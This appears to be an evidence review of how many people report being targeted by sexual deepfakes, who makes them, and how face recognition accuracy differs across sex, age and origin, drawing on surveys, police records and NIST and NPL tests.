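About 2% to 8% of people surveyed say someone has made a sexual deepfake of them, depending largely on how researchers word the question. Men and boys report this at least as often as women and girls, although women make up the great majority of people in the fakes that researchers have collected. Surveys, like police and hotline records, include private individuals whose fakes never reach a public website.

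### Adults in ten countries

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports on a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six European countries, conducted in May and June 2023. In the survey, 2.2% said they had been targets of deepfake pornography. Of all respondents, 1.2% said that someone had made such pornography of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to. Rates were highest in Australia (3.7%), South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%).

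The researchers first asked respondents whether someone had digitally altered an intimate image of them. They asked those who said yes whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. These figures therefore exclude anyone whose altered image was a photo.

In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), 8.0% of respondents said that since they turned 18 someone had digitally altered their face or body, without permission, to show them nude or in a sexual way. That is almost seven times the share of the same respondents who said someone had made a deepfake video of them. The 8.0% covers fake photos, including pictures edited by hand in a program such as Photoshop. The share of adults who knew of an AI-made sexual image or video of themselves probably lay between the two figures. It may be much higher now, because YouGov did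 the survey well before ordinary chatbots could edit a photo on request.

Men were more likely than women to report these experiences. In the 2024 paper, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made a deepfake video of them, and 1.6% of men and 0.8% of women said someone had threatened to share one. For actual sharing, the figures were 1.5% of men and 1.0% of women, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On the wider question about altered images, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women answered yes.

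This is hard to reconcile with the fakes on Grok, where about 80% of the people in sexualized pictures were women, or with deepfake pornography sites, where nearly all were. A popular target is counted many times in most of those collections but at most once in a survey. People also have to know about a fake to report it. Someone threatened with a fake learns that it exists, but a woman whose picture circulates on a forum may never hear of it. Surveys therefore probably capture fakes used for blackmail more reliably than fakes made for the maker's own pleasure.

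Men may also report milder incidents. When respondents described their most significant experience of image abuse of any kind, men were more likely than women to call it funny, sexy or flattering. One Australian man said he and some army friends had been having a laugh. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health.

Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. The 2.2% who reported being victims are about 370 people, so if one respondent in 200 said yes by mistake, those answers would make up more than a fifth of the reported victims. YouGov screened out bots and people who rushed through the questions, which reduces this risk but can't remove it. Men were also more than twice as likely as women to say they had made such videos (1.5% against 0.6%). That difference may be real, or some men may have said yes to everything. The survey is good evidence that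 men are targets too, but weak evidence that they are targeted more often than women.

### Teenagers

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has surveyed American teenagers about "deepfake nudes" in two successive years. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Among those aged 13 to 17, 6% said they had been direct victims and 10% said they personally knew one. Banerji (2025), in Education Week, reports that 1 in 8 of all respondents, including the young adults, knew a victim, but Thorn's press release, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), gives that figure as the rate for teens.

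The next survey, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), ran in November and December 2025 and included 657 people aged 13 to 17. Asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them, 4% said yes. Thorn told respondents that such images look realistic, show a real person, and sometimes come from apps that undress people or swap faces.

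The fall from 6% to 4% could easily be due to chance, since 4% of 657 is only about 26 teenagers. The small numbers also make it hard to compare the sexes. Five percent of boys and 2% of girls said yes, which would be roughly 16 boys and 7 girls if the sample was evenly split.

Thorn recruited the teenagers through parents or caregivers, who had to consent. It acknowledges that children who have suffered severe harm online, or who live in restrictive homes, may be less likely to take part. The teenagers could answer yes, no or "prefer not to say", but not that they were unsure. Thorn did offer that option when it asked whether they had ever seen a deepfake nude of another child, and 13% chose it, compared with 7% who said yes.

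The largest recent estimate comes from a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. According to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that in the past year someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes. In some of the countries, 1 child in 25 reported this.

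The figure of 1.2 million victims is an estimate based on household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. The samples were meant to be nationally representative, and researchers applied each country's rate to its estimated number of children online. Where the rate was 1 in 25, about 40 of the children surveyed reported being targeted. UNICEF's statement does not include the wording of the question, the names of the countries or separate figures for girls and boys. Still, a household sample is better evidence than an online panel of volunteers, and a rate of 4% in a single year is more alarming than Thorn's 4% over a lifetime.

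### What pupils have heard about

Surveys can also ask whether anyone at a school has been a target. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital rights non-profit, surveyed 1,316 students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. Fifteen percent of students, 11% of teachers and 7% of parents had heard during the 2023–24 school year of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The following year, the share fell to 12% of students and 8% of teachers but rose to 10% of parents, according to the center's *Hand in Hand*.

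These figures measure how widely news of a deepfake spreads. One fake that everyone hears about in a school of 1,000 can add 1,000 students to the count, while ten fakes that stay in private chats may add none. The fall among students could mean that there were fewer incidents or that students talk about them less. The 12% is not comparable with Thorn's 4%, although both describe American teenagers in 2025.

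| Source | Who answered | Experience | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 paper | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Deepfake pornographic video made, shared or threatened since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2025 paper | The same adults | Image digitally altered to look nude or sexual since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Thorn, 2024 survey | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Direct victim of a deepfake nude | 6% |
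| Thorn, 2025 survey | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Deepfake nude made of them, ever | 4% |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Own images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year | 4% in some countries |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 1,030 American students in grades 9 to 12 | Heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year | 12% |

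### Victims in South Korea's records

Most deepfake victims recorded by South Korean police and a government-backed support centre are young. The Star's *Police* (2024) reports that, of 527 victims in cases from 2021 to 2023, 59.8% were teenagers, 32.1% were in their twenties and only 1.1% were in their forties.

The support centre, which helps victims of digital sex crimes get material deleted, received 423 reports of manipulated images in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024 (South China Morning Post, *In South Korea, digital sex crimes soar amid rise in AI*, 2025). *Half of deepfake victims are minors* (Lee, 2025) reports that nearly half of those harmed in 2024 were minors. People in their teens and twenties accounted for 92.6% of that year's cases, which the centre's staff linked to the age group's heavy use of social media (The Asia Business Daily, *Digital Sex Crime Victims Surpass 10,000 for the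 First Time*). Their share was 91.2% in 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Digital Sex Crimes*).

Much of the 2024 increase involved schools and universities. That August, the centre set up a special team after deepfakes spread on university campuses and among pupils. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reports that about 800 students told the authorities about intimate deepfakes. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (Baek and Park, 2025), a study for the women and family foundation of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, lists school pupils, university students, soldiers, ordinary adults and people in entertainment among the targets. Many of the Korean targets on MrDeepFakes were K-pop singers, so a researcher who looked only at that site would have learned almost nothing about deepfakes in Korean schools.

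These reports do not break down deepfake victims by sex. The Asia Business Daily's article on 2024 highlights teenage girls, but among victims of all digital sex crimes, including secret filming. In the ten-country survey, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men in South Korea had experienced image abuse of any kind, including abuse involving real pictures. South Korea was also the clearest exception to the general pattern, since in most of the other countries the rates were similar or men's were higher.

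Official records include only a small share of victims. The survey suggests that 3.1% of South Korean adults had been targets by mid-2023, which would be well over a million people, but the support centre received 423 reports in all of 2023. Even if most of the people who told the survey they had been targets were mistaken, the centre would have heard from very few victims.

### What hotlines count

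Hotline totals often mix real pictures with fakes. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline received nearly 25,000 reports in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025* by SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline. The total covers every kind of intimate image abuse, not only deepfakes. SWGfL found that the abuse fell disproportionately on women.

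Hotlines for child abuse material count pictures, and one child may appear in thousands of them. According to PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received reports of 4,700 AI-generated abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025. Some of these images may not show a real child. INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), from the international network of such hotlines, describes a 2,000% rise since 2023 in virtual content, mainly animated or computer-generated, at some member hotlines. The growth is a serious problem for investigators, but nobody can convert it into a number of victims whose likeness was used.

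### Which groups report more

Age makes a large difference among adults too. In the ten-country survey, about 33% of people under 35 reported at least one of five forms of image abuse, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 or over. The five forms were taking, altering, stealing or sharing an intimate image, and threatening to share one. Among LGBTQ+ respondents the rate was 38.5%, compared with 20.5% among others. Umbach and colleagues do not give separate rates by sexuality for altered images, so the size of the gap for fakes alone is unknown.

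Among the teenagers Thorn surveyed in 2025, 6% of LGBTQ+ respondents and 3% of others said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The 6% is not a reliable estimate, because it represents at most five teenagers. The whole sample included only 80 LGBTQ+ people, some of them too young to be asked this question. The adult survey also found a higher rate among LGBTQ+ respondents.

*In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology's report on its first school survey, singles out female and LGBTQ+ students. Among students who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 51% said that girls were more likely to appear in one and 14% said that boys were. This contradicts Thorn's figures, in which 5% of boys and 2% of girls reported having been targets. The students in the Center's survey were giving an impression of their school, which the most talked-about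 cases would shape. But girls may also be less aware of fakes of themselves. The report found that the problem affected teachers too.

There is less evidence about disabled people. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Flynn and others, in which people with a disability were more likely to report that someone had made a digitally altered intimate image of them, as were men, younger people and sexual minorities. *Hand in Hand* discusses students with disabilities at length in relation to other uses of AI, but its chapter on deepfakes has no separate figure for them.

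Thorn found little difference between ethnic groups. Four percent of White teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, compared with 3% of Black teenagers, 3% of Hispanic teenagers and 2% of other teenagers of colour. The groups were small enough that the survey could have missed real differences. Earlier studies that Umbach and colleagues reviewed found higher rates of non-consensual sharing among Indigenous, Black and other minority respondents, but those rates include real photos. None of the surveys described here gives a rate by religion, so fakes targeting women of one faith could be common without showing up in this evidence.

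No survey here measured how many sex workers have been targeted either. Fontana and colleagues found adult content creators among Grok's targets, but their share of the targets doesn't show how likely a sex worker is to be targeted. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation based on 25 victims' accounts, explains why official records would miss many sex workers who are targeted. Platforms usually ask for identifying details before they remove a picture, and giving those details can expose someone who works under another name. A British sex worker, called Laura in the article, found a fake picture of herself kissing a famous person. The police told her there was no way to know whether it was really her, because AI had generated the picture.

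### Who makes the fakes

Most people who reported image abuse in the ten-country survey knew the person responsible, and in almost half of cases that person was a current or former partner. Women were more likely than men to name a current partner (23.6% against 15.2%) and less likely to name a colleague (1.5% against 4.4%). Men made up 56.6% of the perpetrators and women 30.5%.

These figures describe each victim's most significant experience of any kind, and partners probably appear more often in them than they would for fakes alone. Partners are the people most likely to have a real nude photo to share, while making a fake takes only an ordinary photo, which classmates, colleagues and neighbours may also have. AlgorithmWatch describes a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work and argued with a colleague about politics. A few days later the colleague sent fake nude photos and threatened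 to report the refugee to the authorities. In another case, a Polish sex worker's former girlfriend sent AI-made nude pictures to the victim's family. The pictures spread online, the originals showed parts of the house and the neighbourhood, and the victim had to move.

Far more adults report watching deepfakes than making them. In the 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues, 6.2% said they had viewed deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% had viewed it of ordinary people. By comparison, 1.0% said they had created a deepfake of someone, 1.0% had threatened to share one and 0.7% had shared one. In total, 1.8% reported doing at least one of these three things, with the highest rate in the United States (2.6%) and the lowest in Belgium (0.3%). The true rates are probably higher, because people have reason not to admit to making, sharing or threatening to share deepfakes, even in an anonymous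 survey.

In Thorn's 2025 survey, 2% of teenagers said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else, including 3% of girls and 1% of boys. These percentages represent about a dozen people, too few to conclude that girls make more deepfake nudes than boys do.

Most suspects in South Korean deepfake cases are teenagers. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, reports that deepfake cases rose from 52 in 2022 to 548 in 2024, and that 251 of the 318 people accused (79%) were in their teens. In a later crackdown, 61.8% of suspects (895 people) were teenagers and 30.2% were in their twenties, according to The Korea Herald. Police attributed the increase in arrests for online sex crimes partly to better AI tools and partly to a change in the law that widened the range of deepfake offences, so some of the rise does not reflect a change in behaviour.

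News outlets report different figures for the 2025 crackdown. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports 1,553 deepfake offences, while Financial News reports 1,827 cases, of which police cleared 1,462. Both report that 47.6% of suspects were teenagers. In The Korea Times, that share covers all 3,557 people police caught for online sex crimes, so it is not a substitute for The Korea Herald's 61.8%, which covers deepfakes alone.

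Teenagers may be easier to catch than adults. A boy who passes a fake around his class leaves witnesses, while an adult who sells fakes to strangers over a foreign messaging service may leave only an account name. Officials at the forum that The Korea Times covered said that overseas platforms made such crimes harder to punish, and police had sent more than 26,000 requests for data to foreign services. Still, the suspects and victims are so close in age that classmates and fellow students must account for many of the cases.

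### People who never find out, or never tell

Victims who know about a fake often keep it to themselves. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of people who had experienced image abuse had told nobody, and 14.3% had told only friends, family or someone else close to the matter. Another 38.8% had formally reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. The rest preferred not to answer. For every action the survey listed, more of the people who had tried it found it unhelpful than helpful.

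Survey questions can also deliberately cover both real and synthetic pictures. When Thorn asked about sexual extortion, it defined a sexual image as a picture or video, "real or fake", that showed the person nude or mostly nude. Six percent of teenagers said that someone had threatened to show one. The definition is sensible because a threat can frighten a victim whether the picture is real or fake, but it means that the 6% doesn't show how many blackmailers now use AI. Some victims couldn't tell either. For example, a girl who once sent someone a nude photo may not be sure whether a blurred picture with her face on it is the same one.

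Surveys miss victims who don't know that a fake of them exists. A Danish woman in the ten-country survey worried that you could "become a victim yourself without knowing it". Celebrities have fans, agents and sometimes monitoring companies to tell them about fakes. A fake of the dentist might stay in a group chat whose members all have a reason not to tell her, and she would honestly answer in a survey that she had never been a target.

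## Is face matching equally accurate for everyone?

In 2019 NIST tested face recognition software on people of different sexes, ages and origins, and found that most of it was more accurate for some groups than for others. The rate at which software wrongly matched photos of two different people often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate at which it failed to match two photos of the same person usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

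Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US government files: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travellers entering the US. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. In one experiment, which NIST describes in an annex, the software made more than 195 billion comparisons between photos of different people.

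On the immigration portraits, false matches were most common among people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low false match rates for East Asian faces. On American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. False matches were also more common between two women than between two men, although sex made less difference than origin. Children and elderly people had higher false match rates than middle-aged adults.

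Misses followed a different pattern, which depended on the photos. On mugshots, which police take with standard lighting, Black and White people had the lowest miss rates, while Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. On border photos, which officers take quickly and in poorer conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest miss rates, especially if they were older. So the same software could be unusually likely to confuse two Black strangers and still match two mugshots of the same Black man as reliably as it matched anyone else's.

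### Gender Shades

Many people know about bias in face software from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, not face matching. That software did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 evidence review, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The study's most quoted figure is an error rate of nearly 35% on photos of Black women, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*.

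Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited this result, and that of a similar study, as evidence against face recognition. A sex classifier puts one photo into one of two categories that its developers chose, while a face matcher compares two templates and uses no categories. Software that labels a woman as a man may therefore still match two photos of her correctly. But the classification studies prompted NIST to look for similar effects in face recognition.

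### NIST's current figures

NIST still tests the algorithms that developers submit. Its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated with new figures in March 2025, explains how it measures errors in one-to-one comparisons. To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of two people from the same one of 50 groups, defined by sex (two), age group (five) and region of birth (five). To measure misses, it compares a good portrait with a medium-quality airport immigration photo of the same person. Each algorithm has one fixed threshold for everyone.

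The effects of a single threshold can vary widely, as they do with an algorithm from the company Innovatrics that NIST uses as an example in slides from December 2025.

| People compared with others like themselves | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the Polish men. Origin explains only part of this gap, because among men aged 20 to 35 this algorithm's rates differed between regions by a factor of about 15. Age and sex must account for the rest. Face matching confuses two people from the same region much more often than two people from distant regions.

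More accurate algorithms have large gaps too. In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NIST results, the algorithm ranked first in March 2025 made about 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 (about 1 in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about 1 in 15,000). Across the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. These averages are a better guide, because the ratio between the best and worst of 50 small groups tends to be large partly from random error, which is greatest at the extremes.

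Miss rates are low and differ far less between groups. The best algorithm in January 2025 failed to match 0.13% of same-person pairs, or about one in 800.

### Searching a gallery

NIST reports one-to-many search results separately for eight groups: women and men from each of four regions of birth. The gallery contains 727,975 border photos of 349,746 adults. The searches use 858,098 higher-quality photos of 654,431 people, taken at application offices. Only some of these people are in the gallery.

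| Region of birth | Countries include | Women in the gallery | Men in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | China, Japan, Korea | 94,115 | 61,147 |
| South Asia | India, Pakistan, Bangladesh | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| Eastern Europe | Poland, Russia, Ukraine | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal | 10,675 | 12,163 |

NIST used region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because its records list where people were born but not their ethnicity. To make the proxy more reliable, it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which ruled out France, Britain and the United States. It then pooled neighbouring countries to get enough photos. The labels are still coarse, since Nigeria alone is home to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples. The table's eight groups also leave out everyone under 18 and everyone born in the Americas.

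NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery falsely return a match. At that setting, NIST's examples include a false alarm rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women and another about 19 times as high for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

These rates partly reflect who is in the gallery. It has more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so the software has more chances to mistake one East Asian woman for another. NIST also divides each group's rate by the number of its members in the gallery, to estimate how often the software would confuse two people from that group. By this measure, one algorithm was about 60 times as likely to confuse two West African women as two Eastern European women, while another was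 about four times as likely.

The December 2025 figures do not cover age, but earlier ones for searches do. Grother (2022), in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, gives results for a Canon algorithm with a gallery of 1.6 million border photos. He set the threshold so that 0.1% of searches for men aged 30 to 45 who were not in the gallery gave a false alarm. At the same threshold, the rate was about 1% for boys aged 13 to 15 and about 3% for girls the same age.

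### Why the errors differ

NIST explains each kind of error differently. False matches happen mainly because the software rates two people's faces as similar, and they happen even with flawless portraits. NIST attributes the differences between groups partly to training data that include too few people from some groups. A model trained on few West African faces has little data from which to learn how they differ. Developers also generally don't train their models to have equal false match rates across groups.

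Results from Chinese algorithms support this explanation, since their developers probably trained them on many more East Asian faces. A 2011 study cited by the Federation of American Scientists had already found that Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces.

Researchers have often built training sets from photos of celebrities. MS-Celeb-1M, for example, has ten million images of about 100,000 people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early set drawn from news photos, was 77.5% men. Picture editors' choices have therefore affected how well software can tell apart people who have never been in the news.

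Adding more faces from neglected groups helps, but it is hard to do well. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset contains equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Other researchers later noticed that its Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame, which could itself bias a model.

Misses depend much more on the photo. A camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin loses detail that the software needs. A fixed camera also photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. A better camera or better lighting can reduce these problems without any change to the algorithm.

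Critics say NIST's portraits are too clean to show how software performs in real use. NIST accepts that it cannot test every kind of bad photo, but replies that false match rates differ between groups even when the photos are good. Poor photos may widen or narrow that gap, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says nobody has fully worked out which.

Mistakes in government records could also inflate the differences. If one person appears in the files under two names, the software may correctly match the photos, but the test will count a false match. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell face recognition, points out that one of the most accurate algorithms in 2019 had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalia and 0.07% for neighbouring Ethiopia. Such a large gap between closely related populations suggests that something other than ethnicity was involved.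 Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company found differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups, far below NIST's figures. He may be right about his own customers, but outsiders can't check his company's figure the way they can check NIST's.

Record errors cannot fully explain the gaps, though. NIST tests all the algorithms on the same photos, so their gaps would be similar if record errors were the main cause.

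### Which algorithms have narrowed the gap

Even in 2019, a few search algorithms had no measurable differences in false alarms between groups. According to the Security Industry Association, these algorithms came from six suppliers, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. According to NIST's slides, some developers have since dealt with the problem, but the error rates of most leading algorithms still differ between groups.

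The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of some of the best algorithms between 2018 and 2026, all tested by NIST under the same conditions. Some developers had greatly reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups, while others had not, and in some cases the gap had grown. Overall accuracy improved throughout this period, so a buyer cannot assume that a newer or more accurate product has smaller differences between groups.

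IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier of police and border systems, announced in August that its latest search algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's tests and was in the "top tier" for fairness in false alarms. That is the company's own description, but a British laboratory had already tested an IDEMIA algorithm independently.

### Tests for the British police

British police can search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL tested version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec, and the government published the results on 4 December 2025.

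The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photos that 401 people agreed to provide, including selfies and ordinary snapshots. Most of the people were actors or extras, and some were police cadets. NPL searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi origin. The person was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

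With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. When NPL set the threshold at 0.90 on this product's scale, the software gave no false alarms but missed 8.1% of the people who were in the gallery. At 0.80, it missed 1.0% and gave false alarms in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. At 0.70, it missed 0.2% but gave false alarms in nearly a third of searches for people who were not in the gallery.

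| Group | False alarms at 0.80 | False alarms at 0.75 | False alarms at 0.70 | Misses at 0.80 | Misses at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

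At a threshold of 0.80, misses were rare in every group, but the false alarm rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Almost all the false alarms for Black people involved women. At 0.90, there were no false alarms, but the software missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of White people and 2.1% of Asian people. Black men had the most misses at 0.90 and very few false alarms at 0.80. This would be expected if their photos simply tended to get lower scores, since the same threshold would then be stricter for them than for other groups. Black women had many false alarms at 0.80 and many misses at 0.90.

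NPL judged the differences between ethnic groups statistically significant for both kinds of error. The exact figures are less certain because they are based on 60 Black women and 51 Black men. The standard error of the 9.9% false alarm rate is 2.6 percentage points.

Older people did better here than in NIST's results. At 0.80, the false alarm rate was 0.1% for people over 41 and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. This may be because only about a quarter of the custody photos showed someone over 40, so the software had fewer faces of a similar age to confuse them with.

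NIST sums up differences like these by dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

$$\text{MXOG} = \frac{\max(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{(r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n)^{1/n}}$$

The measure is 1 if every group has the same rate. For false alarms in the six groups in the table, it is about 2.6 at a threshold of 0.70 and 4.5 at 0.75. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms for every group but increased the relative differences between groups. At 0.80 the measure can't be calculated, because the rate for White men is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. A claim that an algorithm is a certain number of times worse for one group is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

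The Home Office did not publish the police threshold in its summary, but wrote that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. NPL's figures imply a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false alarm rates differ between groups. The Home Office stressed that trained staff check every result. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

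Cognitec told the trade news site Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version was 5.9. If Cognitec is right, some of the bias came from using old software.

The Home Office had already bought a replacement from IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same test on it for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Across a wide range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on IDEMIA's scale, the software missed no matches and raised no false alarms for any group. At a very strict threshold of 7727, it missed 7.5% of Black people, 4.8% of White people and 2.6% of Asian people. It missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. At a very lenient threshold, the only significant difference in false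 alarms was by age.

This is the strongest evidence that developers can nearly eliminate group differences on clear photos. It doesn't show that the differences disappear on blurred security-camera stills, and the test, with 401 people, was too small to detect errors as rare as those NIST measures.

The National Physical Laboratory has also tested software for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past police cameras in central London. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the software missed 11% of the people on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the list, it gave a false alarm for about one in 5,700 other passers-by. It recognized Black men most often (94%) and White men least often (86%), but that difference could have been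 due to chance. Location and date affected misses slightly more than ethnicity and sex did. At a threshold of 50 or lower, differences between groups in false alarms became statistically significant.

### Are errors below 1% too small to matter?

The Security Industry Association objects that error rates can differ by a large ratio between groups and still be tiny. It notes that error rates for one-to-one algorithms in NIST's 2019 test were generally below 1%, and many were below 0.5%. On mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any sex or race. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for White men, but still only 0.1%.

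This is a fair point about unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison. NIST's answer in its slides is that false matches add up when the software searches a gallery. If the false match rate is *f* and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one of *N* people is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

Suppose the gallery contains 1,000 people, all from the same group as the person in the photo. With the rates in that example, the chance of a false alarm is about 63% for a Black woman, 22% for a Black man and 10% for a White man. An operator would not accept such rates and would raise the threshold, which would cause more misses. Some search algorithms don't compare the photo with every template in turn, and NIST notes that with some of these, false alarms hardly increase as the gallery grows. But with many algorithms, a difference between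 groups that is too small to notice in one comparison becomes very noticeable in a large search.

The Federation of American Scientists adds that error rates rise steeply outside the laboratory. The algorithm that best matched mugshots in March 2026 missed about one match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when matching kiosk photos against visa photos. If the ratio between groups' error rates stays the same as errors become more common, the absolute gap widens.

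A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition, which also offers celebrity recognition, shows how much face-matching results depend on the match threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that the software matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots of other people, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, and that police should use 99%. It also suggested that the gallery might have contained too many people of colour. The ACLU answered that a default that produces such results is itself dangerous. Both were right, and people searching social media for likenesses would be using the 80% threshold, which produces more false matches than 99%.

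By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people. When NIST's first results came out, the Security Industry Association had written that the technology had never contributed to a mistaken arrest in the United States. Bad photos and careless police work contributed to the wrongful arrests, so these cases do not measure the software's accuracy.

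### Faces that AI has made or edited

NIST and NPL ran all of these tests on photographs of real people, not on the AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that a likeness safeguard has to recognize. Their results show which groups' faces the software is more likely to confuse in photographs, but not whether it misses more deepfakes of one group than of another.

In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, Grother set out when a search should always succeed. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, the gallery must contain a photo of the person that is not too old, and the new picture must be of reasonable quality and "not manipulated". A face swap or an AI edit fails the last condition by definition.

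Software can match some generated faces, as GIPHY's detector did with Stable Diffusion's pictures of celebrities. But results for a list of famous people whom the generator draws well don't show whether accuracy differs between groups.

There are reasons to expect accuracy to differ between groups, although the differences could go either way. Software is more likely to miss a fake when the generator copies the face badly, so if a generator is worse at reproducing the faces of one group, software will find fewer fakes of that group. Some of those fakes would also be less convincing to viewers, though people who know the woman in a picture may still recognize her. False matches could increase if a generator gives similar, average-looking faces to people from a group that was rare in its training data, because an invented person might then resemble several real people in a gallery.

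Faces in posted pictures and videos are also often small or turned to one side. Grother showed that comparing images of 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for different people. Turning the head raised both kinds of error. These results were not broken down by group, and it would be a mistake to apply the ratios from passport-style portraits to a sideways face in a blurry clip.

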